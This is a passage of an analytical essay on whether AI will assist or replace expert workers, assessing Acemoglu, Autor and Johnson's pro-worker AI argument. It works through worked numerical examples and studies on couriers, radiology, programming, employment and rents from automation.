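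None of the five categories describes what AI surveillance does to the workers being watched. They do the same tasks as before with the same expertise, which is just as scarce. The system automates part of a supervisor's job, so "automation" fits the supervisor, but the workers being watched suffer most. A definition based on expertise therefore leaves out what Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson consider one of the worst uses of AI at work.

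### The speech tool for deaf couriers

The essay's simplest example provides the best evidence. Food couriers in China often have to phone customers for a door code or directions, because many people live in large gated complexes. Phoning is easy for most couriers but a serious obstacle for deaf ones. One delivery platform added an AI tool to its app that makes the calls for deaf couriers.

*Empowering Inclusive Work* (Chen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) used the platform's records to compare deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers with couriers who have no disability, before and after the tool arrived. Chen and Hoffman explained in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026) that the courier picks a standard message or types one, and a natural-sounding voice tells the customer that the courier is hearing-impaired and what the courier needs. The researchers also spent a couple of days working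 alongside deaf couriers. They saw few problems in restaurants, where picking up an order is routine, and more when the couriers had to reach customers.

Before the tool, deaf couriers earned about 10 percent less per hour than other couriers, although the platform paid everyone the same rates per delivery. They were slower at the last stage and got over 30 percent more bad ratings. Bad ratings were rare, but each one brought a fine, and the fines explained about a tenth of the pay gap. Deaf couriers also worked longer hours and were much less likely to quit, probably because they lacked alternatives. Those interviewed by Sixth Tone, a news outlet that covers China, had previously worked in factories, on building sites and as dishwashers, jobs they described as "low skill, low wage".

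The researchers used difference-in-differences. Suppose deaf couriers earned 27 yuan an hour before the tool and 30 after it, while other couriers went from 30 to 32. Deaf couriers' pay rose by 3 yuan, but it would probably have risen by 2 without the tool, as other couriers' pay did. The method attributes the remaining 1 yuan, a third of the original gap, to the tool. It assumes that pay in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

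| Gap between deaf and other couriers | Share of the gap that the tool closed |
|---|---|
| Speed of delivery to the customer | About three-quarters |
| Very late deliveries | All |
| Bad ratings | About two-thirds |
| Hourly pay | About one-third |

Deaf couriers also extended their lead in working hours and became even less likely to quit. Speed improved mostly in the final stage of delivery, and the benefits were strongly concentrated among couriers with profound hearing loss, who can't hear even shouted speech. We would expect this pattern if the tool caused the change, but not if something unrelated did. A rival platform soon introduced a similar tool, and the results hold when the researchers leave out the months when only the first platform had one.

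The exact numbers are less certain. Jamison (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Work for Americans with Disabilities*, reports that the pay gap fell from 8 percent to 3 percent, apparently based on an earlier version of the study. By those figures, the tool closed more than half of the gap rather than a third. Chen and colleagues are still updating the paper, so the estimates may change again. The platform has also paid one of the researchers for unrelated work.

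The essay's summary also differs from the researchers' more recent account. It dates the tool to 2024, while Chen and Hoffman say the platform introduced it in mid-2022. According to the summary, the tool closed the whole gap in customer reviews and put deaf couriers ahead of others in performance. The claim about reviews is now too strong, since about a third of the gap in bad ratings remained.

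Acemoglu and colleagues expect some readers to doubt that such a simple tool fits their definition. They answer that it makes deaf couriers' skills and expertise more valuable, because it lets them perform as well as their greater experience would suggest. The study offers little support for this. If the tool had made experience more valuable, the most experienced couriers should have gained the most, but Hoffman told the Hoover Institution that the gains didn't differ significantly with experience or earlier productivity. It seems more accurate to say that the tool removed a barrier.

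The tool also doesn't create a new task. Couriers already phoned customers, and the tool now speaks for some of them, so one could say it automates a small task or lets a new group of workers do an old one. But the essay says that "pro-worker AI, as we define it, is a new task-creating technology". The example with the strongest evidence of higher pay therefore fails the strict test, even though the tool clearly helps disadvantaged workers.

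The tool hardly hurts other couriers' earnings because so few couriers are deaf. China has about 12 million delivery workers, and Meituan, one of its largest delivery platforms, had a little over 10,000 with hearing impairments in 2025. If half of all couriers were deaf, the tool could noticeably reduce the others' earnings. The authors would then have to call its effect ambiguous, as they do for the AMT Assistant.

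### Ride-hailing, newcomers and incumbents

Ride-hailing apps also removed a barrier, but they let in so many new drivers that existing drivers' street knowledge and taxi permits lost their scarcity value. Acemoglu and colleagues note that millions took up the work even though it offers low pay and little security, and that the newcomers now vastly outnumber the earlier drivers.

The endnote's figures for 2000 and 2018 allow a rough comparison of the gains and losses. If the apps caused the whole fall in drivers' relative income, and all 288,971 drivers from 2000 were still driving in 2018, each of them lost 12 percent of an average worker's income. The 491,400 newcomers' total gains would exceed those losses if driving paid them, on average, more than their next best job by over about 7 percent of an average worker's income (288,971 × 12 ÷ 491,400). That is plausible but far from certain.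 The estimate also leaves out what permit owners lost when their permits fell in value.

The fall in drivers' pay may be smaller than it looks. The income figures are annual, so if many newcomers drive part-time, the average falls even if nobody earns less per hour. The comparison also starts in 2000, about a decade before Uber, so other causes had years to affect pay. The authors do cite a separate study, by Berger, Chen and Frey, for their claim that the apps reduced drivers' wages. The driver counts may be too low, because the survey behind them probably misses many people who drive as a sideline. The authors also cite an estimate of slightly over 2 million American gig workers in 2018, nearly all in ride-hailing and delivery.

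"Building Pro-Worker AI" treats competition between workers differently from case to case. The authors think Schneider's assistant is likely to be pro-worker even though it might bring such competition, but they count competition against ride-hailing, which they say is not pro-worker. This is defensible because an engineer who uses the assistant still has to be an engineer, while a driver who uses the app no longer has to know the city. The same distinction separates the AMT Assistant from the Automator. A buyer or a government could also check for it before a tool spreads by asking what training the job will still require.

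But it works only for jobs that already required substantial training. It can't distinguish Empowerment Companion from Amazon Flex, or explain why the couriers' tool deserves support. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that pro-worker AI has even more potential in jobs that don't need a degree than in conventional white-collar work. Some of those jobs, such as an electrician's, require a lot of expertise. But for cleaners and couriers, hourly pay, working hours and control over their own work would be better measures of whether a tool helps them than how scarce their knowledge is.

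## Whether AI will assist experts or replace them

The AMT Assistant and Schneider Electric's tools help trained workers only as long as the job still needs a trained worker. Acemoglu and colleagues expect most expert work to keep needing one, because they think AI is too unreliable to do it alone. An automation tool, they write, "must deliver near-flawless performance almost all the time". Nobody would accept a spreadsheet that invented numbers or a surgical robot that froze during a bypass operation. They also mention an AI-powered vending machine that customers talked into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish. A tool that advises a person can be wrong much more often and still be useful, since the person can ignore bad advice.

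### How reliable a replacement has to be

Suppose an expert costs $50 per task, a mistake costs $1,000, and the AI costs almost nothing to run. Replacing the expert saves $50 on every task, so it pays when

AI's error rate − expert's error rate < cost of the expert ÷ cost of a mistake

The right-hand side is 5 percent here, so if the expert gets 3 percent of tasks wrong, replacement saves money as long as the AI gets no more than 8 percent wrong. If a mistake costs $1 million, the AI can make at most one extra mistake per 20,000 tasks. If a mistake costs less than $50, replacement saves money however often the AI fails. Requiring near-flawless performance therefore makes much more sense for surgery than for routine office work.

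The employer can also keep the expert and add the AI:

| Arrangement | Expert's time | Error rate | Expected cost of mistakes | Total per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | $50 | 3% | $30 | $80 |
| AI alone | $0 | 7% | $70 | $70 |
| Expert with AI | $35 | 2% | $20 | $55 |
| Better AI alone | $0 | 4% | $40 | $40 |

With the first AI, an expert using it is the cheapest arrangement, as Acemoglu and his co-authors expect. Once the AI's error rate falls to 4 percent, the AI alone is cheapest, even though it still makes more mistakes than the expert did. Better AI would help the expert too, but the two together can never cost less than the $35 for the expert's time. If the AI's error rate drops below 3.5 percent, the expert keeps the task only by spending less time on it.

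Employers might also use experts mainly to check AI's work, which could greatly reduce demand for experts even if AI stays too unreliable to work alone. Suppose a check costs $5 of an expert's time and catches four out of five mistakes, which the expert then fixes for $50 each. If the AI gets 10 percent of tasks wrong, about 2 percent would still be wrong after the check, the same as for the expert with AI in the table. But each task would take only $9 of expert time, so the employer would need fewer than a fifth as many experts unless customers bought more, even though people and AI would still be working together.

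The reliability argument applies to current AI. Acemoglu and colleagues say the core tasks of teachers, health workers and craft workers are ill-suited to full automation "at least at present", and they expect the division of labor to shift as the technology matures. Whether experts remain valuable after that depends on what else they contribute.

### What could keep experts useful

Acemoglu knows from experience that an accurate tool can still fall well short of producing finished work. After injuring both arms in 1997, he began dictating with Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a speech-recognition program that got about 95 percent of words right (*Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, July 2026; Chinese version in Huxiu, *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会*, 2026). The makers of a recent version claim 99 percent accuracy in ideal conditions, but users still have to proofread because one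 wrong word can change the meaning of a sentence. At 99 percent accuracy per word, a 200-word email has only about a 13 percent chance of containing no mistakes.

The same arithmetic applies to jobs that consist of many tasks. Digital Today reports Acemoglu's example of an X-ray technician, who does 30 tasks, from organizing patients' histories to storing mammograms. If an AI did each task correctly 95 percent of the time, it would complete all 30 without a mistake only 21 percent of the time. Acemoglu thinks many jobs could survive if AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, can't switch between tasks as easily as people do. An agent that corrects its own mistakes would succeed more often than this calculation suggests. An employer can also automate 25 of the tasks and give the other five to fewer technicians.

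Acemoglu uses Dragon's history as a warning that good technology can take decades to reach people. He blames much of the delay on corporate trouble, including a buyer that went bankrupt within months and later owners who focused on hospitals and businesses. However, consumers did get speech technology from other companies. According to the February essay, speech tools have spread on smartphones since Apple introduced Siri in 2011, and deaf couriers in China now depend on one.

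Accountability could protect some experts regardless of error rates. Acemoglu doubts that society will readily let AI take full charge of air traffic control, psychotherapy or the management of companies. A law can also require a licensed person to sign off on a decision. But one doctor can sign many AI-written reports in a day. Such a law protects the occupation's legal role, but it protects most of the jobs only if it also requires the doctor to spend time on each case.

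Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't fully put into words, may also protect experts. It protected them from conventional software, but AI can learn some of it from examples. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that companies already train AI on their own employees' work, after which "the human expert becomes expendable". Tacit knowledge probably protects experts better where nobody records it, as in much physical work.

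Acemoglu makes a more general argument in his July essay. People learn from a few examples, by trial and error and from each other, while AI finds patterns in enormous amounts of data. He concludes that combining the two is better than making one imitate the other, and compares them to Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak at Apple. But he also cites the calculator as a machine whose intelligence is quite unlike a person's, and calculating machines ended most of the work of people who did arithmetic for a living. Two different abilities complement each other when a task needs both, but if either is enough, employers will tend to use the cheaper one.

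### Do people and AI do better together?

Experts can stay useful as partners or checkers only if they add something to what the AI can do alone. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of a person and an AI do better than either alone while others do worse than one of them, and they want more research on how to design effective combinations.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatoq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI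 73 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent.

The difference between these two cases was typical. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and lose when the AI was better, presumably because people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it. Results were also better for creating things, such as text, than for making decisions, though few experiments tested creation. Most of these experiments used AI much weaker than today's, so the averages are out of date. The pattern is a bigger problem for the collaboration argument than the averages are, because AI now outperforms people at more tasks.

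A later trial in medicine fits this pattern. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, randomly assigned 92 doctors to work through written cases with or without GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it, so the doctors added little to its performance on these cases. Real patients are harder because a doctor first has to find out the relevant facts, which a written case already provides.

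AI also tends to help beginners more than experts. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents became faster and better, while the best ones became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. In the February essay's categories, this is mostly expertise-leveling, because the tool passed on to newcomers some of what the best agents knew.

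Experts may not be good judges of whether AI helps them. Becker and colleagues (2025), at the research organization METR, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. By February 2026, METR estimated in a follow-up that programmers who returned from the first study took about 18 percent less time with AI, although it could not rule out a small slowdown. METR considered the new data unreliable because many programmers were by then unwilling to do some tasks without AI. The first result was good evidence about the tools of early 2025, but it was out of date within a year.

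The most convincing success is in breast cancer screening. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In a randomized trial of more than 100,000 women, software first scored each scan in the AI group, and a second radiologist read only the high-risk ones. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that this found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. Gommers and colleagues followed the women for longer and reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group developed cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that the AI group did no worse.

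The trial supports the view that AI and experts can do better together, since radiologists still made every decision. It also shows that good collaboration can reduce the need for experts. Hospitals short of radiologists can use the saved hours to shorten waiting times, while hospitals with enough could hire fewer.

### What AI could do by late 2026

In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues wrote that AI "is not ready to automate most expert work". In April, according to Hemmadi (2026) in *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*, Acemoglu rejected forecasts by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that automation would be widespread within a few years. He also told MIT Technology Review, in a comment that MIT reposted, that marketing AI agents as replacements for people is "just a losing proposition".

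The claim looks weaker for work that people do entirely on a computer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics research. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Some of its answers looked wrong at first, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions.

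These calculations were well defined, which suits AI. One failure in 50 is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 10 percent. But suppose a physicist's day costs $500 and a wrong answer costs $10,000. Replacing the physicist then saves money if the AI's error rate is less than about 5 percentage points higher, and the measured rate of 2 percent is well within that. People's role as checkers also seems less secure when the AI finds errors in their work.

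Such a model automates the calculation. It levels expertise if a graduate student can now get a result that used to require a specialist. It might also create new tasks. At $3 each, physicists can afford thousands of calculations they would never have had time to do, and somebody has to decide which ones are worth doing and what the results mean. That work takes a lot of expertise, but AI may be able to do it too.

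Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its AI wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Engineers increasingly direct and review the work. Daily code output per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, though more code doesn't mean proportionally more useful software.

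AI has automated writing code at Anthropic. It has also created a new task, directing large numbers of AI agents, which hardly anyone did a few years ago. If writing code was the easier part of the job, Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that experienced engineers will become more valuable and beginners will find it harder to enter the field, as happened with accounting clerks. The prediction reverses if AI also becomes better than engineers at review. Other companies will probably take longer to see these changes, because Anthropic builds the tool and its staff know it better than almost anyone.

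Driverless taxis leave much less for drivers to do. In November 2026, Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Earlier that month, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A machine can be safer than people on average and still lose permission to operate because it makes mistakes that people rarely make.

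Waymo is an example of automation as the essay defines it. The service needs people to clean, charge and repair the cars, but most of that work uses existing expertise, so it is closer to an increase in existing kinds of work than to new work.

None of this disproves the claim, which says only "most". Nurses, electricians and teachers do much of their work with their hands or face to face, and nothing comparable has happened to them. But the reliability argument was supposed to hold for expert work in general, and it no longer holds for some of the most demanding mental work. It now applies mainly to jobs that involve physical skill, personal contact or legal responsibility, or where mistakes are unusually serious.

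### What has happened to employment

Studies from three countries find no fall in total employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, which suggests that AI is not yet replacing experts on a large scale. But two of the studies find signs of trouble for young workers.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use payroll records to track US employment. In the first version of their study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sums up the August 2026 revision, which uses more data, as "no widespread displacement", with a gap for young workers that has widened to 19 percent.

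The 19 percent gap measures employment in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. Suppose employment starts at 100 in both groups. If it rises to 110 in the less exposed occupations, a 19 percent gap puts the exposed group at about 89. If it rises to 125, the same gap puts the exposed group at about 101, slightly above where it started.

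The first version controlled for changes that affected a whole company, so a bad year at particular employers can't explain the result. In that version, the decline also appeared mainly where people used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it, which supports the essay's distinction between the two. But occupations also differ in other ways. For example, technology companies hired unusually many programmers in 2021 and 2022 and may have cut back on beginners for reasons unrelated to AI.

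In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). The bank found no discernible fall in total headcount, but hiring can drop sharply before headcount changes much. If a company with 1,000 employees normally hires 30 young people a year and cuts this by a fifth, after three years it has only 18 fewer employees than it otherwise would.

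Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weaker economy or some other common cause. AI may still have had an additional effect in some occupations, but a fall in youth hiring is poor evidence of that by itself.

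Together, the studies indicate that mass displacement by 2026 is very unlikely and some harm to beginners is fairly likely, at least in the United States. They can't show what will happen as companies adopt the models of late 2026, since most of the data come from earlier models. They also don't measure whether experienced workers' expertise has become more valuable, which would require data on pay.

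A decline in junior hiring would weaken the collaboration argument even if experts do well now. Radiologists and senior programmers learned to spot mistakes by doing simpler work for years. If AI does that work, employers may save money on beginners today but have too few people able to check the AI in ten years. No single company has much reason to prevent this, because an employee it trains can leave for a competitor.

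### The 5 percent estimate

Acemoglu expects AI's effect on jobs to be slow. In 2024 he estimated that it would take over no more than about 5 percent of the work people do within ten years. His July 2026 essay, in Huxiu's translation, explains the number as the product of two guesses:

work AI takes over = share AI could fully automate × share of that which employers do automate

Acemoglu expected that by the end of the decade AI would be able to automate simple office and mental tasks, which make up about 20 percent of the work in the US economy. He assumed, based on how electricity and computers spread, that employers would automate only about a quarter of these tasks within ten years, or about 5 percent of all work. He expected work that needs judgment, social skills or physical dexterity to take longer to automate.

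Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. The gain from AI is roughly the share of tasks it affects times the average saving on each. In Acemoglu's 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks and reduces their cost by 14.4 percent, which gives a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. In June 2026, Lichtenberg reported a productivity gain of 0.55 percent and GDP growth of 1 to 1.5 percent.

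The meaning of the 5 percent has also changed slightly. Ozturk notes in *The Economist versus Acemoglu* that the 2024 calculation covered tasks that AI could automate or assist with. Acemoglu now describes the 5 percent as work that AI will replace.

Since the estimate multiplies two uncertain numbers, it is very sensitive to both:

| Share AI could automate | Share of that automated in ten years | Work AI takes over | Productivity gain at 14.4% savings |
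|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3.6% |

The first guess now looks too low. Research calculations in physics are not simple mental tasks, and neither is much of the programming that AI does at Anthropic. Acemoglu concedes in the July essay that models have improved far faster than he and many others expected. He did not recalculate the estimate, but replied that few applications have appeared that are both easy for companies to adopt and able to transform how they work.

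The second guess is therefore the crucial one. Acemoglu points out that New York and London had power stations in 1881, but only about half of factories and homes used electricity by the 1920s. Companies will also have to reorganize work around AI, and he cites several studies that found no significant productivity gains at most companies that adopted it. The comparison with electricity is probably too pessimistic, since factories needed new wiring and often new buildings, whereas most offices already have the computers AI needs. But the employment data so far fit his forecast better than they fit predictions of imminent mass unemployment.

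Five percent of the work in an economy with about 160 million workers is equivalent to 8 million full-time jobs. Even so, the estimate seems low given the February essay's expectation that AI will automate core parts of many occupations, from customer service to medical diagnosis. Those occupations employ many millions of Americans, so the estimate could be right only if their automation is partial or takes much longer than ten years.

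### The dispute with The Economist

On 17 August 2026, *The Economist* published an article titled "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing", along with a hostile review of Acemoglu's new book. Much of it criticized his older research on why some countries are rich. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’* reports that, on AI, the magazine attacked the 2024 calculation, which former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers had also criticized. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) summarizes the charge as pessimism "to the point of losing credibility". According to Ozturk, the magazine also called pro-worker AI an attractive but obvious idea.

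Acemoglu first responded on X that the article "feels like a hit piece". *The Economist* published his full reply on 21 August. Il Post's *L'"Economist" contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026) reports that he called the article hostile, weak and in bad faith. He objected especially to its use of anonymous economists who supposedly say what they really think of him after a few drinks. He asked whether the magazine would print a letter claiming that, after some drinks, most people tell him *The Economist* is no longer worth subscribing to.

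His complaint about the sources is fair. The only critic the magazine named in that passage, the blogger Noah Smith, says it never interviewed him and took the quotation from an old tweet. But bad sourcing doesn't make the 5 percent estimate right, and Acemoglu has conceded that he missed the rise of AI agents. Ozturk adds that Acemoglu may also have underestimated what AI can do for scientific research.

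Ozturk argues that this calls for a new number but leaves the rest of Acemoglu's case intact, because who controls AI matters more as it becomes more powerful. That is true of Acemoglu's warnings about concentrated power. The case for pro-worker AI is less secure because, although faster progress makes displacement more serious, it also shortens the time in which people can add to the AI's work. The charge that pro-worker AI is a self-evident idea is weaker, since economists such as Gans dispute both the definition and the policies.

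### Preparing for AGI and for its absence

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think AGI is distant, but they argue that pro-worker AI makes sense even if that is uncertain. People can use the expected arrival of AGI to argue against almost any long-term investment other than AGI itself. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore want to "build judiciously for numerous possible futures", many of which don't include AGI.

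A simple calculation supports Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson. Suppose a pro-worker tool costs $100 million to develop and produces $30 million of benefits a year for ten years. If AGI makes it useless after two years, it returns $60 million, a loss of $40 million. Otherwise it returns $300 million, a gain of $200 million. Leaving aside interest, the investment is worthwhile unless the chance of AGI within two years is above 83 percent. Software that companies can build quickly and profit from soon is therefore a reasonable bet even for someone who expects AGI fairly soon.

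The argument is less reassuring for workers. Somebody who spends five years and $200,000 on training to earn an extra $20,000 a year needs another ten years to break even. If AI took over the occupation in their seventh year of work, they would be worse off for having trained. Most people train for one occupation at a time, so they can't spread the risk as a government can. Acemoglu and colleagues ask why anyone should advise workers to invest in their expertise if its market is about to collapse. They treat the question as a reason not to plan around AGI, but a 20-year-old choosing a career still has to consider it.

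The essay also uses two definitions of AGI. It first quotes OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work, but later describes AGI as machines that exceed *all* human capabilities. The second is much harder to reach, which makes it easier to call AGI distant. But translators can lose their livelihoods even if AI can't repair a boiler. Futures in which AI replaces experts in many occupations but not in others may be the most important to prepare for.

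Acemoglu has since questioned whether current AI is moving toward general intelligence. In October he asked, "Is the problem superintelligence or distorted intelligence?" (quoted in Gans 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). He accepted that the models have "impressive capabilities", but argued that pursuing goals autonomously is not the same as being intelligent, since plants and insects do it too. The distinction may matter for safety, but it matters much less for wages, because an employer deciding whether to replace an expert cares about what the AI costs and how often it is wrong.

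Preparing for many futures should include preparing for an early arrival of AGI. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in calling for people to prepare for AI's economic transformation, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. If machines did most valuable work better and more cheaply than people, making expertise more valuable would no longer be a realistic way to support most households. They would need other income, such as payments funded by taxes on capital or returns from owning a share of it. The February essay acknowledges that a tool that let anyone do anything would create "profound societal challenges", but almost all its proposals are for a world in which people still earn their living from their expertise.

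## Whether the market underinvests in pro-worker AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that pro-worker AI tools are good for firms as well as workers, but their informal assessment is that firms mostly aren't adopting them. They raise this as a puzzle, because companies should be eager to buy AI that helps their trained workers do more. They could sell more with the same staff, or the same amount with fewer hours of work.

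Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson doubt that pro-worker AI tools attract little investment only because they work badly, earn too little or might soon be overtaken by AGI. They put more weight on misaligned incentives, which they call a market failure, though economists usually define that term more narrowly.

### What counts as a market failure

In the strict sense, a market fails when a different arrangement could make some people better off and leave nobody worse off. This usually happens because the people who make a decision don't bear all of the harm it does or receive all of its benefits, as when a factory pollutes a river without paying for the damage. An outcome can be very bad for many people without being a market failure in this sense.

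Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour and could earn $25 elsewhere. The $15 difference is the worker's rent. The effect of automating the task depends on what the machine costs:

| Machine's cost per hour | Firm | Worker | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Saves $20 | Loses $15 | Gains $5 |
| $35 | Saves $5 | Loses $15 | Loses $10 |
| $45 | Keeps the worker | No change | No change |

With the $20 machine, the market hasn't failed, although the worker may deserve help. The firm could pay the worker the lost $15 and still save $5. The $35 machine saves the firm only $5, which is too little to compensate the worker. Society spends $35 to free up an hour of work worth only $25 elsewhere. The firm automates anyway because it compares the machine's cost with the $40 wage.

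The $10 loss depends on why the job pays an extra $15. If the extra pay compensates the worker for danger, the worker loses nothing by moving to a safer job at $25, and society gains the $5 that the firm saves. The example also assumes that the worker and the firm can't agree on a lower wage. At $30 an hour, both would be better off than with the machine. But a union contract might prevent a pay cut, or the firm might be paying $40 because people work harder when they have a good job to lose.

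The same gap can stop a firm from creating new work. Suppose a new service would bring in $35 an hour and needs a worker who costs $40 but could produce only $25 elsewhere. Society would gain $10 an hour, but the firm would lose $5, so it doesn't offer the service. This example is closer to what Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson need to show, because they claim that the market creates too few new tasks as well as too much automation.

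### Why buyers might automate too much

The essay gives two reasons why managers might choose automation even if another technology would produce more. First, a firm in conflict with a union may automate to depend less on union members, strengthen its position in negotiations and perhaps eventually get rid of the union.

A machine that costs more than the workers it replaces can still be worth buying if it helps the firm lower the wages of those who remain. Suppose a firm employs 100 union members at $40 an hour who could each earn $25 elsewhere. It replaces 10 of them with machines that cost $45 an hour each, which adds $50 an hour to its costs. If the union then accepts $38 for the other 90, the firm saves $180 an hour on their wages and gains $130 overall. The workers lose a total of $330 an hour, so society is $200 an hour worse off after counting the firm's gain.

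The second reason applies even without a union. If only a firm's own experienced staff know how to make a very profitable product, those staff can probably demand a share of the profit, which gives managers a reason to make them easier to replace. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz analyze this choice mathematically in *Steering Technological Progress* (2021). In their model, specialized production is more efficient, but specialized workers are harder to replace and can therefore demand higher pay. Firms therefore choose technologies that make workers more replaceable, even if this makes production somewhat less efficient.

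Both are market failures in the strict sense if the firm gains less than the workers lose. If the machine costs less than the value of what the workers could produce elsewhere, the result is still efficient, even though the firm's motive may be unfriendly.

### How much rents have mattered

The main evidence is *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in May 2026. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were immigrants, and estimated what share of each group's tasks machines took over between 1980 and 2016. The estimate combines the industries a group worked in, how much routine work it did there, and how far robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery had reduced each industry's labor share. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost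 15 to 20 percent of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few.

Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for lost rents in two ways. The first compared people within the same group. If automation only reduced demand for the group's work, it should lower all members' pay by a similar percentage. If firms also targeted jobs that paid a premium, pay should fall further among the group's better-paid members. For every 10 percentage points of tasks a group lost to automation, pay fell relative to less exposed groups by about 16 percent among its lower-paid members and by 25 to 30 percent between its 70th and 90th pay percentiles.

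The second method is meant to identify high-rent jobs directly. The signs are higher pay than similar people get in other industries or occupations, larger losses when workers are laid off, and low quit rates, since people rarely quit a job that pays much more than they could get elsewhere. By all three measures, the groups most exposed to automation moved out of high-rent jobs. The estimates suggest that the automated jobs paid 19 to 45 percent more than the workers' alternatives, with a central figure of 35 percent.

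Automation accounts for 52 percent of the increase in wage inequality between the groups, including 10 percentage points from lost rents. Lost rents therefore account for about a fifth of automation's contribution, or about a tenth of the total increase. Dizikes (2026), in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, mistakenly attributes about a fifth of the overall growth in inequality to lost rents.

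Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the cost savings from automation would have raised total factor productivity by 3 percent over the whole period, but that the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of that gain. "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity," Acemoglu told Dizikes. Losing those jobs also reduced automation's contribution to average real wages from 4.5 percent to 0.5 percent.

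A simplified version of their calculation shows where the 60 to 90 percent comes from. Take a worker who could earn $1.00 elsewhere, and a job that pays 35 percent more, or $1.35. A machine that does the job for 30 percent less saves the firm 40.5 cents. The worker loses 35 cents, so society gains only 5.5 cents:

| Rent in the automated job | Saving from the machine | Firm saves | Worker loses | Society |
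|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 36¢ | 20¢ | Gains 16¢ |
| 35% | 30% | 40.5¢ | 35¢ | Gains 5.5¢ |
| 50% | 30% | 45¢ | 50¢ | Loses 5¢ |
| 35% | 50% | 67.5¢ | 35¢ | Gains 32.5¢ |

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the 35 percent from data, but the 30 percent saving is an assumption. They took it from research on industrial robots and applied it to all automation because they lacked figures for software and other machinery. If the typical saving were 50 percent, lost rents would offset only about half of the gain. The finding that automation removed high-rent jobs is therefore much more secure than the finding that it barely raised productivity.

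The measurement of rents is also open to question. A job might pay more because it is unpleasant, so Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for working conditions with a 1977 survey, which reduced one of their main estimates from 37 to 28 percent. The survey only gives averages for whole industries, but the evidence on quitting also suggests that unpleasantness doesn't fully explain the higher pay, since people don't usually stay in unpleasant jobs. Know-how that is useful only in a particular job is harder to rule out as an explanation. A laid-off machinist may lose pay because the next employer has no use for those skills, and the lost pay isn't a rent in the study's sense.

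Acemoglu and Restrepo rely partly on the fall in an industry's labor share to infer how many tasks it automated. But the French study by Barany, Patel and Siegel found that firms' labor shares did not fall as their routine jobs disappeared. If this also holds in the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure of automation is less reliable than it looks.

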